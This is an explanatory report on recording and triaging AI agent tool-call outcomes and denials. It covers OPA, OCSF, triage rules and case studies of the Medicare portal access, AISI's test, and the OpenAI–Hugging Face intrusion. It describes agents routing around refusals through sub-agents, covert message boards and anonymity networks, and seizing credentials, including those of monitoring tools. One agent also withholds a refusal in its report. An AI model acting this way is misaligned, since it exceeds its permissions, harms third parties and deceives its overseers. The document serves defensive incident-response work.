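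Irrelevant events in the log can also mislead. On macOS, the sandbox may block a shell from opening the terminal, which doesn't affect the command the shell runs. If the command then fails because of a compiler error, the log contains both a failed tool call and an unrelated denial. The recorder should compare the path in the denial with the path in the error message before attributing the failure to the sandbox. If it can't compare them, it should keep both facts and leave the cause undetermined.

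### Decision logs in Open Policy Agent

Many gateways leave the decision to a separate program. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source one. The gateway sends it a description of the request, OPA evaluates its rules and returns an answer, and the gateway acts on it. OPA can log each evaluation. If the proxy in the build run used OPA, a shortened entry for step 4 might look like this:

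```json
{
  "decision_id": "d2a7...",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.390Z",
  "path": "network/allow",
  "input": {"sandbox": "sbx-a", "host": "packages.example.org"},
  "result": false,
  "bundles": {"network-rules": {"revision": "37"}}
}
```

The `path` field names the rule, and `bundles` gives the version of the rules. OPA can also return the decision ID with its answer, so the proxy can copy the ID into its own record.

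The proxy still needs its own record, because OPA doesn't block anything. OPA's log entry shows that it returned `false`, but a faulty proxy could have forwarded the request anyway. If the proxy can't reach OPA, OPA has nothing to log, so only the proxy can record that policy evaluation failure.

OPA also has a third kind of answer. If no rule produces a value, the result is undefined and the `result` field is missing. This can happen because the host isn't on any list, because somebody misspelled the rule's path, or because OPA hasn't loaded the rules yet. Most gateways block in all three cases. Only the unlisted host is a denial, and the other two are policy evaluation failures. Policy writers can separate them by adding a default:

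```
default allow := false
```

With this line, an unlisted host gives `false`. An undefined result then indicates that something is wrong with the policy system.

OPA normally sends its decision log to a server in batches. It can drop entries if its buffer fills or if they exceed a per-second limit set by the operator, so its log can have the same gaps as Codex's forwarded events. An operator who relies on this log for audit should set up alerts for dropped entries.

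### Status and disposition in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

Security teams often collect events from many products in one place. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives them common field names. Its `status` field records whether the activity succeeded or failed, and its `disposition` field records what a security control did about it. The build run needs both:

| Step | Status | Disposition |
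|---|---|---|
| 4. Refused download | Failure | Blocked |
| 5. Mirror down | Failure | Allowed |
| 7. Download by the sub-agent | Success | Allowed |

With `status` alone, steps 4 and 5 look the same. A vendor could also record the block in step 4 as "Success" because it worked as intended. Anyone searching for denials should therefore search by disposition.

OCSF has no separate value for a negative result, so the failing tests in step 3 would be recorded as a success, with the details elsewhere. The disposition "Error" is probably the closest match for a policy evaluation failure, though it also covers other errors.

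NVIDIA uses OCSF events in an agent sandbox. When the sandbox denies a network request, the event's `status_detail` field records whether no rule matched the request or a built-in protection blocked it. An administrator can then tell whether adding the host to the allowlist would help. The sandbox also logs a fingerprint of each new policy it loads, so an investigator can work out which rules applied at the time.

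### Outcomes in the Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's draft has five outcomes: "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated". It has none for a negative result, a policy evaluation failure or an unknown result. An implementer has to record an unreachable policy service as "denied" or "failure", and two companies may record it differently.

The nine standard reason codes for a denial suit payments and signed messages better than coding agents. They cover an insufficient trust level, a missing capability, a replayed action, a reused one-time value, an outdated timestamp, a revoked agent, a sanctions match, a wrong sequence of operations and an unknown action. None covers a forbidden host or file path, or a person's refusal. A custom code should start with the company's prefix, as in `ACME_HOST_NOT_ALLOWED`.

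Some standard codes can also hide a fault. A slow clock could make every request look outdated. If a harness resends a payment after a broken connection and gets "replay detected", the first attempt may have worked, so the agent shouldn't conclude that the payment was refused.

The draft also has a record type for errors, with categories that include "authorization". This gives an implementer two valid ways to log step 4. The relevant fields would be:

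```json
[
  {
    "action_type": "tool_call",
    "outcome": "denied",
    "deny_reasons": ["ACME_HOST_NOT_ALLOWED"]
  },
  {
    "action_type": "error",
    "outcome": "failure",
    "action_detail": {
      "error_category": "authorization",
      "recoverable": true
    }
  }
]
```

A search for denied actions would find the first version and miss the second. The simplest fix is a local rule that an error record with the category "authorization" must have the outcome "denied". Timeouts have the same overlap, since "timeout" is both an outcome and an error category.

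The two meanings of "success" appear even in Sharif's example of a single payment. All six records give "success" as the outcome, but two of them precede their action and mean only that it was authorised. Every record must state its phase, so a reader can take "success" before execution to mean "authorised" and "success" afterwards to mean "completed". The draft doesn't define which meaning applies to records written while an action is running.

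### A decision procedure

The following procedure uses decision events where they exist and keeps guesses separate:

1. Collect every decision event for the tool call and the programs it started.
2. If a component forbade the operation that failed, record a policy denial with the component, the rule and its version.
3. If a rule required approval, record an escalation. A refusal by the reviewer turns it into a policy denial, and an approval means continuing with the steps below.
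4. If the policy system crashed, timed out or returned no verdict, record a policy evaluation failure and whether the action went ahead.
5. If the action was allowed and there is a result, record a runtime error if it didn't complete, a negative result if it completed with an unwelcome answer, and a success otherwise.
6. If the decision or the result is missing and no other record can replace it, record the outcome as unknown. Error text can go in a separate field as a hint.

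A tool call can contain many operations, so each denied operation should have its own record. The call counts as a denial if a denied operation made it fail. For example, if `make install` finishes despite a refused attempt to open the terminal, the call is a success with a denial attached.

Applied to the build run, the procedure gives these results:

| Step | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User's request | None | The user acted, so there is no agent action to classify |
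| 2. Reading the repository | Success | The harness received the files |
| 3. Running the tests | Negative result | The test program finished and reported failures |
| 4. Download from the package host | Policy denial | The proxy's "deny" under rule version 37 |
| 5. Download from the mirror | Runtime error | The proxy's "allow", followed by no answer |
| 6. Writing outside the workspace | Policy denial | The kernel's record of the refused write |
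| 7. Delegation and download | Success, twice | The sub-agent started, and the proxy allowed its download |
| 8. Report to the user | Success | The harness delivered the message |

Steps 7 and 8 count as successes even though both may belong in a security investigation. Whether to investigate them is a separate judgement and shouldn't change the logged outcome.

### What to return to the agent

The agent acts on whatever the harness returns. In the Codex code change, a test checks that the message for the model contains "failed in sandbox" followed by the command's output. Codex had already classified the failure as a likely denial, but those words could also describe a crash inside the sandbox. An agent that mistakes a refusal for a crash may keep retrying. The opposite mistake may lead it to give up on a task that would have worked a minute later.

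For step 4, the harness could return:

```json
{
  "outcome": "policy_denial",
  "refused_by": "network proxy",
  "message": "This agent may not contact packages.example.org.",
  "retry": false,
  "next": "Ask the user for approval, or stop and report the refusal."
}
```

For step 5, it could return:

```json
{
  "outcome": "runtime_error",
  "message": "mirror.example.net is allowed but did not answer.",
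  "retry": true,
  "wait_seconds": 20,
  "attempts_left": 2
}
```

A rate limit is a temporary denial, and the agent may try again after a set time. After a policy evaluation failure, the harness can retry the check a few times, then stop and alert an operator, since the agent can't repair the policy service. If the outcome is unknown, the agent should find out whether the action took effect before doing anything else.

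The harness has to write these fields itself and keep them apart from the tool's output. Otherwise, a malicious server could return text that looks like a denial and recommends an "approved" mirror under the attacker's control.

The denial message should give the agent enough information to attempt the task honestly, but it doesn't need to explain the whole policy. For example, "This agent may not contact this host" is useful, but "Only sub-agents may contact this host" would practically suggest step 7. Some *nono* denials can include the command-line option that would permit the action. This helps a person at a terminal, but a harness should remove the option before the text reaches an agent that could restart the program with it set.

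Even a clear message won't stop a determined agent, or one that keeps trying things. The harness should enforce the denial by rejecting identical requests without running them, for as long as the rule and the agent's permissions stay the same. It should also include the list of refused hosts in any delegation. With that list, it could have asked the user in step 7 before the sub-agent contacted a host that the proxy had just refused to the main agent.

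## Deciding which failures are security incidents

A security incident is an event or series of events that breached or seriously threatened the limits set for the agent. Deciding whether an action was part of one usually requires several records and some knowledge of what the agent was supposed to be doing.

Any outcome can be harmless or serious:

| Outcome | Harmless example | Security incident |
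|---|---|---|
| Policy denial | The proxy refuses a package host that nobody has added to the allowlist | A hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send out a password file, and the proxy refuses |
| Runtime error | The mirror is down | The harness crashes because an intruder has replaced a file it needs |
| Negative result | The tests fail because of a bug | A fingerprint check reports that someone has swapped a package |
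| Policy evaluation failure | The policy service restarts and the gateway blocks requests for two seconds | Someone overloads the policy service, and the gateway lets everything through |
| Success | The agent reads the repository | An agent gets something that a rule was meant to keep from it |

In the build run, the refused download in step 4 looks routine by itself. The dead mirror in step 5 is an ordinary runtime error. The agent looked for another source after the refusal, but the allowlist permitted that source, so the policy worked as intended.

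The blocked write in step 6 is probably harmless too, because `make install` often tries to copy files into system directories. If the path had been the proxy's settings file, that one denial would justify an investigation.

Step 7 succeeded, but together with step 4 it is probably an incident. Whether it is depends on why the sub-agent had a looser rule. If the company gave sub-agents wider access because their downloads pass through a malware scanner, nothing went wrong. If nobody meant a refused agent to get the package this way, the agents breached the limit even though the proxy applied every rule correctly. An investigator should treat it as an incident until someone produces a recorded exception. The agent's motive doesn't affect this classification, although it may affect what the company does next.

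The judgement should go into a new record that points to the old ones:

```json
{
  "assessment": "case-0412/1",
  "records": ["run-7731/0019", "run-7731/0031", "run-7732/0004"],
  "triggered_by": "refused host reached by another agent",
  "judgement": "suspected_incident",
  "judged_by": "analyst-07",
  "replaces": null
}
```

If the analyst later finds an approved exception, they append a second assessment that replaces this one. The original outcomes, "denied" and "succeeded", do not change.

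### Triage rules for sequences

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a blocked request shouldn't quietly turn into a search for another route unless someone can see and control the change. That is a good principle for triage, which is the quick sorting of events into those that need an investigation and those that don't. The following sequences deserve an alert:

| Sequence | Common innocent cause | First response |
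|---|---|---|
| After a denial, the agent pursues the same goal by another route | The policy offers an approved alternative | Check whether the new route has the same protection |
| One agent collects denials for many different resources | A new project with an incomplete allowlist | Pause the agent and read its task |
| A denial, then success under another identity | A person approved the action and ran it themselves | Pause both agents and trace the delegation |
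| Errors in the policy system or the recorder | An outage or a full disk | Stop risky actions, then look at what the agent did just before |
| A gap in the log | A crash | Compare the log with the enforcement point's records |

A log doesn't contain goals, so software needs something it can compare, such as a host, a file path or a payee. A rule for steps 4 and 7 could look like this:

```
alert when
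    first.verdict = "deny" and later.verdict = "allow"
    and first.host = later.host
    and first.user_request = later.user_request
    and first.actor != later.actor
    and nobody approved the host or changed the rule in between
```

Without the last condition, the rule would fire every time an administrator added a missing host to the allowlist. Grouping the records by user request works better than grouping them by time window, because an agent may return to a refused download days later.

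The rule misses the workaround if the sub-agent gets the same package from a third host. Matching on the file name, `libparse-2.3.tar.gz`, would catch that, but it would also flag a sub-agent that used the permitted mirror from step 5. The company could avoid this by excluding hosts that the main agent is allowed to use.

When denials are spread over many resources, the number of different resources matters more than the number of denials. An agent that requests one blocked host 40 times is probably stuck in a loop, while one that requests 40 blocked hosts once each may be searching for one it can reach. Counting across runs also helps, since 40 agents could each try a different host.

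Recorder errors need a faster response than most denials because they reduce what an investigator can learn later. The most likely cause is a full disk, but if the recorder stopped seconds after a denial, someone should check the cause before restarting the agent.

SC Media, a security trade publication, suggests four other signals: a credential used from an unexpected place, a tool outside the agent's task, output more than three standard deviations above its usual volume, and more calls to other services than the delegation allows. These are useful, but probably none would fire on step 7, where the sub-agent used its own credential and a permitted tool to make one ordinary download. Each signal compares an agent with its own expected behaviour, but the problem in the build run is visible only when two agents' actions are viewed together.

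SC Media also proposes that companies test their readiness for such cases by checking whether they can trace any active credential to a responsible person within two minutes. Without that link, the analyst may pause the wrong agent.

### Why alerting on every denial fails

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day (all numbers here are invented). Policy rules deny 300 of them, and 3 of those denials each belong to a different incident. The company could send an analyst every denial, or only those that are part of a suspicious sequence. Suppose the rules that detect these sequences catch 2 of the 3 incidents and also flag 12 harmless denials.

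| | Every denial | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 300 | 14 |
| Incidents caught | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 297 | 12 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 14% |
| Minutes per alert | 5 | 15 |
| Analyst time per day | 25 hours | 3.5 hours |

Alerting on every denial would catch more incidents if analysts read every alert, but that would take more than three full-time analysts. Because only 1% of the alerts would be real incidents, the analysts would probably start closing them unread within a week or so.

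The result for sequences depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Here the rules flag 12 of 297 harmless denials, or 4%. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the company would get 87 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts would be real. A rule that sounds specific can therefore be little better than no rule, because harmless denials far outnumber harmful ones.

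The sequence rules also miss one incident a day. An analyst can estimate how many they miss by reading ten unflagged denials a day, chosen at random. With one real incident among 286 unflagged denials each day, this would find about one missed incident a month. Most missed incidents would still go undetected, but the analyst would learn that the rules miss some.

What the company misses may also change when it switches models. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which a fixed set of monitoring rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others, because the rules worked well only when failures followed a few recurring patterns. The company should therefore replay known incidents and repeat the random checks each time it switches models.

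Neither approach catches incidents in which no action was denied. For those, the company needs alerts triggered by the action itself, such as an agent contacting a stranger or changing its own permissions.

### How default severities hide denials

Many companies send their logs to a central system through syslog, a standard format that gives each message a severity from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debugging). Operators often discard or ignore anything below a chosen severity to save money and attention. Sharif's draft assigns the severity from the outcome alone:

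| Outcome | Severity | In the build run | Kept by a filter at "error" | Kept by a filter at "notice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3, error | Step 5, if recorded as a failure | Yes | Yes |
| Timeout | 4, warning | Step 5, if recorded as a timeout | No | Yes |
| Denied | 5, notice | Steps 4 and 6 | No | Yes |
| Escalated | 5, notice | None | No | Yes |
| Success | 6, informational | Step 7 | No | No |

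A filter set at "error" drops every record with the outcome "denied". Of the events in steps 4 to 7, the central system would receive at most the record of the dead mirror, the only event that needs no investigation. An analyst would conclude that the agent had network trouble, which is also what the agent reported.

Lowering the filter to "notice" brings back both denials but still drops the sub-agent's download, so no sequence rule could connect the download with the refusal. Tombstones also count as successes, so a filter at either level would hide deletions.

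A denial logged as an authorization error with the outcome "failure" has the severity "error" and passes the filter. Two harnesses could therefore report the same refusal to the same company, and analysts would see only one of the records.

"Notice" is a reasonable severity for a single denial, since most denials are harmless. The central system should still receive every audit record and run the sequence rules on all of them before any filtering, and it should give any resulting alert its own severity. If full records are too much to send, the recorder can send only each record's identifiers, resource, verdict and outcome.

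### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, and it lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

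The agent had already met restrictions elsewhere. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to a different agency, Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks there, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

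Notification took almost three months:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

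OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. It could still reconstruct what the agent had done, so the main problem was probably that nobody had looked at the right records in June. The failed attempts at the health institute could have been a warning. A rule that compares hosts would have missed the sequence because the agent moved to a different agency's site. A rule that pauses an agent after it tries to bypass an access control might have stopped it before it reached the Medicare portal, though no public timeline shows how long after the failed attempts it got there.

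OpenAI waited at least another 29 days after documenting the breach before telling Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI has learned that it is better to inform those affected "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

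Even after this wait, the email was wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed them, but OpenAI's later public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), includes them among the things the agent retrieved, according to IT-Online. OpenAI has found no access to individual medical records. The company could have sent a preliminary notice in August and corrected it later, just as an analyst can replace an assessment.

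The same review found activity on other Australian sites that is harder to classify. At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. At the health institute, the agents' attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. In either case, a server's log might show ordinary successful requests. An investigator needs the site owner's access policy as well as the agent's log to decide whether these were incidents.

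Searching old records for such cases is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Under such a law, a company would need to decide in advance how much suspicion is enough to trigger a report.

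### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught its own incident much faster. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

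The hour covers only the time from alert to containment. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to between 25 and 28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. General network monitoring caught it afterwards, because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI is now adding such monitoring.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept its code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

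The agent did all of this without breaking out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Alerts based only on denials by AISI's own proxy would therefore have missed most of the incident. But the agent did meet refusals on other people's systems. It used the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project, and that workaround triggered the alert.

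The comparison with Australia is a little unfair to OpenAI, because 122 runs are much easier to watch than billions. AISI's test was also designed to bring out dangerous abilities, so incidents were far more common than in ordinary office work. Still, AISI's analysts started from one odd connection and could read the agent's activity within minutes. A company that has to request logs from three departments first would struggle to contain an incident within an hour.

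### What automated fault-finding can add

After an alert, someone has to find where the run went wrong, and a long run may have thousands of records. Researchers are trying to automate this with language models that read the log and identify the responsible step.

Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods tested on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs, found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Long-context models also did poorly at locating the errors that people had marked in TRAIL, a collection of agent traces.

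Newer methods analyze how events depend on each other. DeFA builds a graph of these dependencies and traces the failure backwards through it. On Who&When, it identified both the agent and the step responsible more accurately than the other methods its developers evaluated. CEG-Agent similarly links events, errors and outcomes in a graph of causes. Both have to infer which event influenced which, so audit records that already contain the source of each input should help them, as Shah and Kathrotia's planted-fault test suggests.

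A failure may not have one responsible step, which makes it harder to classify. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of code changes that passed their tests but contained security flaws. The flaw rarely originated in the edit that introduced it, and judges agreed more often on the type of cause than on the exact turn. In the build run, one investigator might blame the delegation in step 7, and another might blame the administrator who wrote the looser rule weeks earlier, a decision that isn't in the run's log.

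A bigger limitation for security is that these benchmarks start with a known failure. The build run ended in a working program, so nobody would send its log to a fault-finder. A monitor that checks every run for unsafe behaviour would be a better fit, but on a safety benchmark for coding agents, off-the-shelf models caught at most 49% of violations in coding and terminal runs. Agents in that benchmark failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. The report in step 8 is an example of the first kind of violation, because the agent should have told the user about the refusal and didn't.

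Automated fault-finding tools are still unreliable, so for now they are best used to help an analyst decide which records to read first. AISI combined automated scanning of its transcripts with manual review by experts, which seems right at this stage. An analyst shouldn't close a case opened by a sequence rule just because a scanner found nothing.

### Microsoft's taxonomy and MAST

A company that investigates many cases also needs consistent names for their causes, so that it can count them. Two taxonomies from 2025 are candidates. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues proposed MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

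Microsoft's taxonomy separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or other people. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. Its categories include poisoned memory, incorrect permissions and ways to bypass human approval. It is useful for asking how someone could attack or misuse a system, what harm could follow, and which control is missing.

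MAST is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, drawn from runs in which groups of agents failed at their tasks. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design or ignored instructions, breakdowns between agents, and missing or faulty checks of the result. MAST helps developers find out why agents didn't finish their work. An agent that repeats a harmless step until it runs out of money would easily fit the taxonomy, but an attack that doesn't disrupt the task may not count as a failure.

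An analyst can't use either taxonomy to decide whether a particular denial is an incident, because both classify causes and the analyst has to establish the facts first. It makes sense to use both for the build run. Microsoft's "incorrect permissions" category would lead the company to the sub-agent's looser proxy rule. MAST's "information withholding" would fit the delegation if the main agent didn't mention that the proxy had just refused the same host.

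## What the logs showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents in the build run got around a refusal by using a route that the rules allowed. OpenAI's security staff faced a real and far larger case in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to run ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents had no direct internet access and installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. They turned Artifactory into a message board and a way out to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

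Most of the timeline comes from the report OpenAI published in August. By then the company knew the outcome, which makes every early alert look like an obvious warning. It's fairer to judge each decision by what staff knew at the time.

### The port sweep of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones get an answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages for each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

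OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, though the staff may have thought that port sweeps were normal in a hacking test. The responders had already found that the agents had breached their limits, which made this a security incident even without hindsight. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and the package service wasn't their target.

The situation was also worse than the responders seem to have realised. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. OpenAI can date these accounts to the minute, so some record of them must have existed, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the responders checked it. By 29 June, agents were running their own code inside the service.

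The message board also existed before July. Agents posted the first message on 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden.

### The outage and the restart

The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The outage would have looked like an ordinary runtime error on a status page. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user, changed settings and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that the service had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known weaknesses. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

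The response was suited to a server with a security hole, but later evidence supports the broader reading that agents were working together and would look for another hole. On-call staff had found the message board eight days before, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or understand its significance. The finding apparently never reached the people who decided when to restart.

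In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. He reports that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Unless the preserved storage included them, the deletion destroyed part of the record of how the board began.

On 6 July, the rebuilt service answered three attempts to reach outside addresses with HTTP 400, which normally means the request was malformed. That code doesn't show whether a new restriction had blocked the attempts, but the log entry may have made the repair look successful. About 35 hours later, another request reached a public bug tracker.

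Stopping the run on 27 June probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack came from later runs and used a different vulnerability. A thorough investigation might have prevented it. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack while the earlier board and internet access existed, so the model may have picked up these habits in training. Anyone who knew that in early July would have had a good reason to delay the restart.

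### The refused connection of 9 July

On the night of 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls denied the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. This is the first sequence in the triage table, a denial followed by another route to the same goal.

OpenAI mentions no alert about the refusal, and no alert of any kind between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the entire attack on Hugging Face.

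A single refused connection wouldn't normally justify paging anyone, and the control had worked as intended. The successful request was also harder to recognise because it came from the package service, Artifactory. A network log would show Artifactory contacting an outside host, which is routine for a package service. An analyst would have needed Artifactory's own log to identify the agent behind the request, then the network log to find the earlier refused connection.

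Other agents had been on the internet since 8 July, so an alert about this refusal would not have caught the first escape. But the alert could have come more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. In hindsight, OpenAI should have searched its outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's address then, but its report doesn't mention such a search.

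The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Staff connected the requests to ExploitGym but had no indication of a link to Hugging Face. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered its role in that break-in on 20 July while investigating these attacks, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

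Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's tool for monitoring the agents.

### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI had difficulty telling which research workload had made a request because many of them shared one Artifactory credential. It stopped giving that credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July. This didn't solve the problem, because the new message board used an interface that required no login, as Willison notes, and on 9 July Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Separate credentials for each run would have helped only if the service had also refused anonymous requests.

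Outside OpenAI, account names pointed to the wrong people. The agents used credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online, so some of their requests appeared to come from ordinary Hugging Face users. They also stored stolen data and attack code on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", in the account of another person whose password or key had leaked.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from this account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

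Matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two attackers can find the same leaked credentials. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI's own service, and together with the shared storage account it made coincidence unlikely. But the companies were lucky to have these traces. Nobody had designed them as correlation identifiers, and a more careful attacker could have avoided leaving them.

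### Hugging Face's reconstruction

On 27 July, Hugging Face, the victim, published its full account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted the 23-page report with what OpenAI had released by then. Openness was easier for Hugging Face because it had to reassure its users but didn't have to explain why its own agents had attacked someone.

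According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The records came from its own platform, including the machines that process datasets, and from a "launchpad", a sandbox on another company's cloud that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It matched them to commands and then to events on its own platform.

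Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks this down by day:

| Date in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions took place before then, so the records of most of these earlier actions must have come from the launchpad's logs. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have known what happened on its own machines but little about how the attackers had prepared.

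The total is a minimum because Hugging Face retrieved only part of the launchpad's logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted code. The two companies' timelines also differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the first command Hugging Face recovered that ran with administrator rights on an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of this kind, on what appears to be the same sandbox, to 11:34. Each company could list only the earliest event in its own evidence, so the first confirmed event may have happened hours after the actual first one.

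Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when a language model that sorts security signals connected several of them. Language-model agents then analyzed more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of days.

Commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they were full of attack code, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face's advice to choose and test such a model before an incident is sound, although the company had a reason to emphasise it because its business depends on open models.

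### Copies that the attackers left in public

Some evidence didn't depend on either company's logs. *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence firm's article in SC Media, describes two public repositories that the agents used to exchange files. The firm's monitoring had automatically catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. The objects cover only eight hours and 36 minutes of the campaign, but the agents were expanding their access during that time.

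The second collection was much larger. The agents had split attack code into fragments and stored them in links on a public link-shortening site. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how outside researchers followed chains of these links and reassembled over 80,000 pieces of code. Three of the researchers work at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had also tried to use.

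Hugging Face told them that it already had copies of this code but hadn't known about the list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. Some of the links contained credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked. Hugging Face therefore seems to have learned less from the collection than outsiders, who can use it to check parts of the story without relying on either company.

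### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

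Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", although there was more than one. This is understandable, because many agents could look like a single attacker in the launchpad's logs.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The agents had posted messages by creating folders with long names inside Artifactory, so a directory listing preserved the conversation. The message board was useful evidence but a poor audit log, because the agents chose their own names. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a project phase and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

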